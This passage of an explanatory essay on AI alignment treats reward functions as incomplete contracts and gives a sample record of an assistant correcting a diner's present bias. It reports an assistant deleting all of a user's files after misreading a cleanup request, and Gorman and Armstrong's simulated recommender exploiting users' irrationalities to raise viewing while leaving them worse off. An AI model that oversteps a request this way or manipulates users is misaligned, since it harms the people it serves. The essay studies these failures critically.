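In 2018 Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared reward functions with contracts. Economists have long held that contracts are incomplete, because the parties can't foresee everything, writing more terms costs money, and courts can't verify every fact. In employment, law, custom and shared norms fill the gaps. A worker carrying boxes walks round a vase in his way, although his contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers can't solve the problem by writing longer reward functions, and that AI systems will need some access to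 the norms that complete human contracts.

Language models learn many of these norms from text, so they start with an advantage over the box-carrying robot. They can still misread an incomplete request. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for help cleaning up his desktop and the assistant deletes all his files. OpenAI wants the assistant to work out which actions depend on guesses about the user's goals, and to ask where appropriate.

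A contract also sets out what happens when nobody has agreed on a term, and who hears disputes. A record of a dropped deviation can likewise give the assistant a default for situations the designer didn't test, and name someone the diner can complain to.

### A sample entry

The entry below, for the late dessert order, combines these proposals and is not a published standard. The details of the diner's life are invented.

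| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deviation | At noon she asks for dessert on 27% of days. At nine she orders it on 73% of evenings. |
| Evidence | Six months of choices. Noon choices alone give dessert a value of −1 and evening choices alone give +1, so random error with the same values can't explain the difference. The designer assumed that she gives later events half weight. These choices can't confirm that figure. |
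| Treatment | Tonight's pleasure (4) and tomorrow's tiredness (6) count equally, so dessert is worth −2. If the weight is really 0.9, it is worth −1.1. The assistant doesn't suggest dessert at night. If she orders one, it reminds her once of what she said at noon. |
| Reason for dropping it | She says that being tired at work bothers her more than missing dessert. |
| Standard, and who chose it | Her own meta-preferences. The designer chose this standard, and the diner agreed to it at three in the afternoon. Nobody has asked her at nine. |
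| Conditions tested | Dinners at home, ordered between eight and ten, before a working day. |
| Outside those conditions | The −2 doesn't apply. The assistant follows her latest request and asks if she hasn't made one. |
| What reopens the decision | She ignores the reminder on more than half the evenings in a month, her working hours change, she reports sleeping well after dessert, or a year passes. |
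| How she can object | "Order it anyway" works immediately, at any hour. She can delete this entry herself. The designer answers written complaints within a week. |

The engineer can see from this entry that the diner's complaint is about a correction, that the correction rests on an assumed weight, and that she agreed to it in the afternoon. He could start by asking her about the correction at nine.

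The entry has to count objections at any hour because the assistant already discounts what she wants in the evening. If the assistant also treated an evening complaint as a symptom of present bias, she could never object while the correction was affecting her. Counting her objections weakens the correction. If she would prefer the assistant to refuse her outright, she can ask for a stricter entry, which would have to state when she made the request and how she can withdraw it.

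A company that trains one model for millions of people can't write an entry for each of them, so its entry for a bias would have to cover a group. The entry would need to record whose answers the company corrected, how many of those people endorsed the correction, and how the company combined their views. Otherwise, an average could hide a minority who have good reasons for choosing as they do, as with the students who needed to hear about the Pell Grant.

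### Who should be allowed to read it

An accurate account of someone's weaknesses also helps anyone who wants to exploit them. Suppose a food delivery company earns money on every dessert it sells. If it reads the entry and moves 100 offers from noon to nine, it can expect to sell 46 more desserts, and the diner loses 2 on each.

In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong argue that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their preferences. To get its way, a system that knows only what people want has to offer them some of it, while one that knows only their irrationalities doesn't have to offer anything in return.

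They illustrate this with a simulated recommender that picks one video a day from 1,000 and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Each video has five features that relate to what she enjoys, such as its genre, and five that work on her irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The chance that she finishes the video is

$$P = e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

where Δ_R measures how far the video is from her preferences and Δ_p how far it is from the tricks that work on her. Watching it is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to her, compared with whatever else she would have done. The tricks raise the chance that she watches but add nothing to the value.

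Suppose one video has Δ_R² = 0.05 and Δ_p² = 0.6, and another has Δ_R² = 0.2 and Δ_p² = 0.1. She would finish the first 52% of the time and gain 5 from it. She would finish the second 74% of the time and lose 10. The recommender picks the second.

On average across 150 simulated users, a recommender with information about both their preferences and their irrationalities got them to finish about 77% of its videos but left them worse off by 2.4. One that chose the video each user would like best got them to finish only 46% but left them better off by about 3. Of the recommenders that maximised viewing, the one that began with information about only the users' preferences harmed them least, although the harm increased as it learned their irrationalities.

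The numbers follow from assumptions that Gorman and Armstrong chose, including that the tricks have no value in themselves. They also cite a real experiment in which people sometimes clicked links because they had trouble finding what they wanted, so a system that maximised clicks would have made the site worse for them.

They advise teaching an AI people's preferences directly, instead of teaching it people's biases and letting it deduce the preferences. A designer could partly follow this advice by giving the assistant only part of the entry. To judge a lighter dessert, the assistant needs separate figures for the pleasure (4) and the tiredness (6). It doesn't need to know that the diner gives later events half weight, because the designer used that figure only to work out the other two.

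However, the assistant could easily recover it. Given the 4, the 6 and the fact that she orders dessert on 73% of evenings, it can assume the usual choice rule, solve 4 − 6w = 1 and find that w is one half. Similarly, the simulated recommenders that started without information about the users' irrationalities learned them from what people watched, and gradually came to behave like the one given full information. Withholding the entry therefore only delays a system that exploits the bias. The simulated users were better off only when the recommender had a different goal.

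Restricting access still makes sense for human readers. The diner has to see the whole entry, because otherwise she can't object to it. An auditor looking for abused corrections needs to know the deviation, the standard and the share of answers the developer discounted, but rarely whose answers they were. A public specification can name present bias without helping anyone exploit it, since psychologists have described it for decades. The hours at which a particular woman gives in deserve the same protection as her medical records, and companies that sell to her shouldn't see them. If the delivery company also runs her assistant, it can't decide alone who has access, and someone outside the company has to check how it uses the entry.
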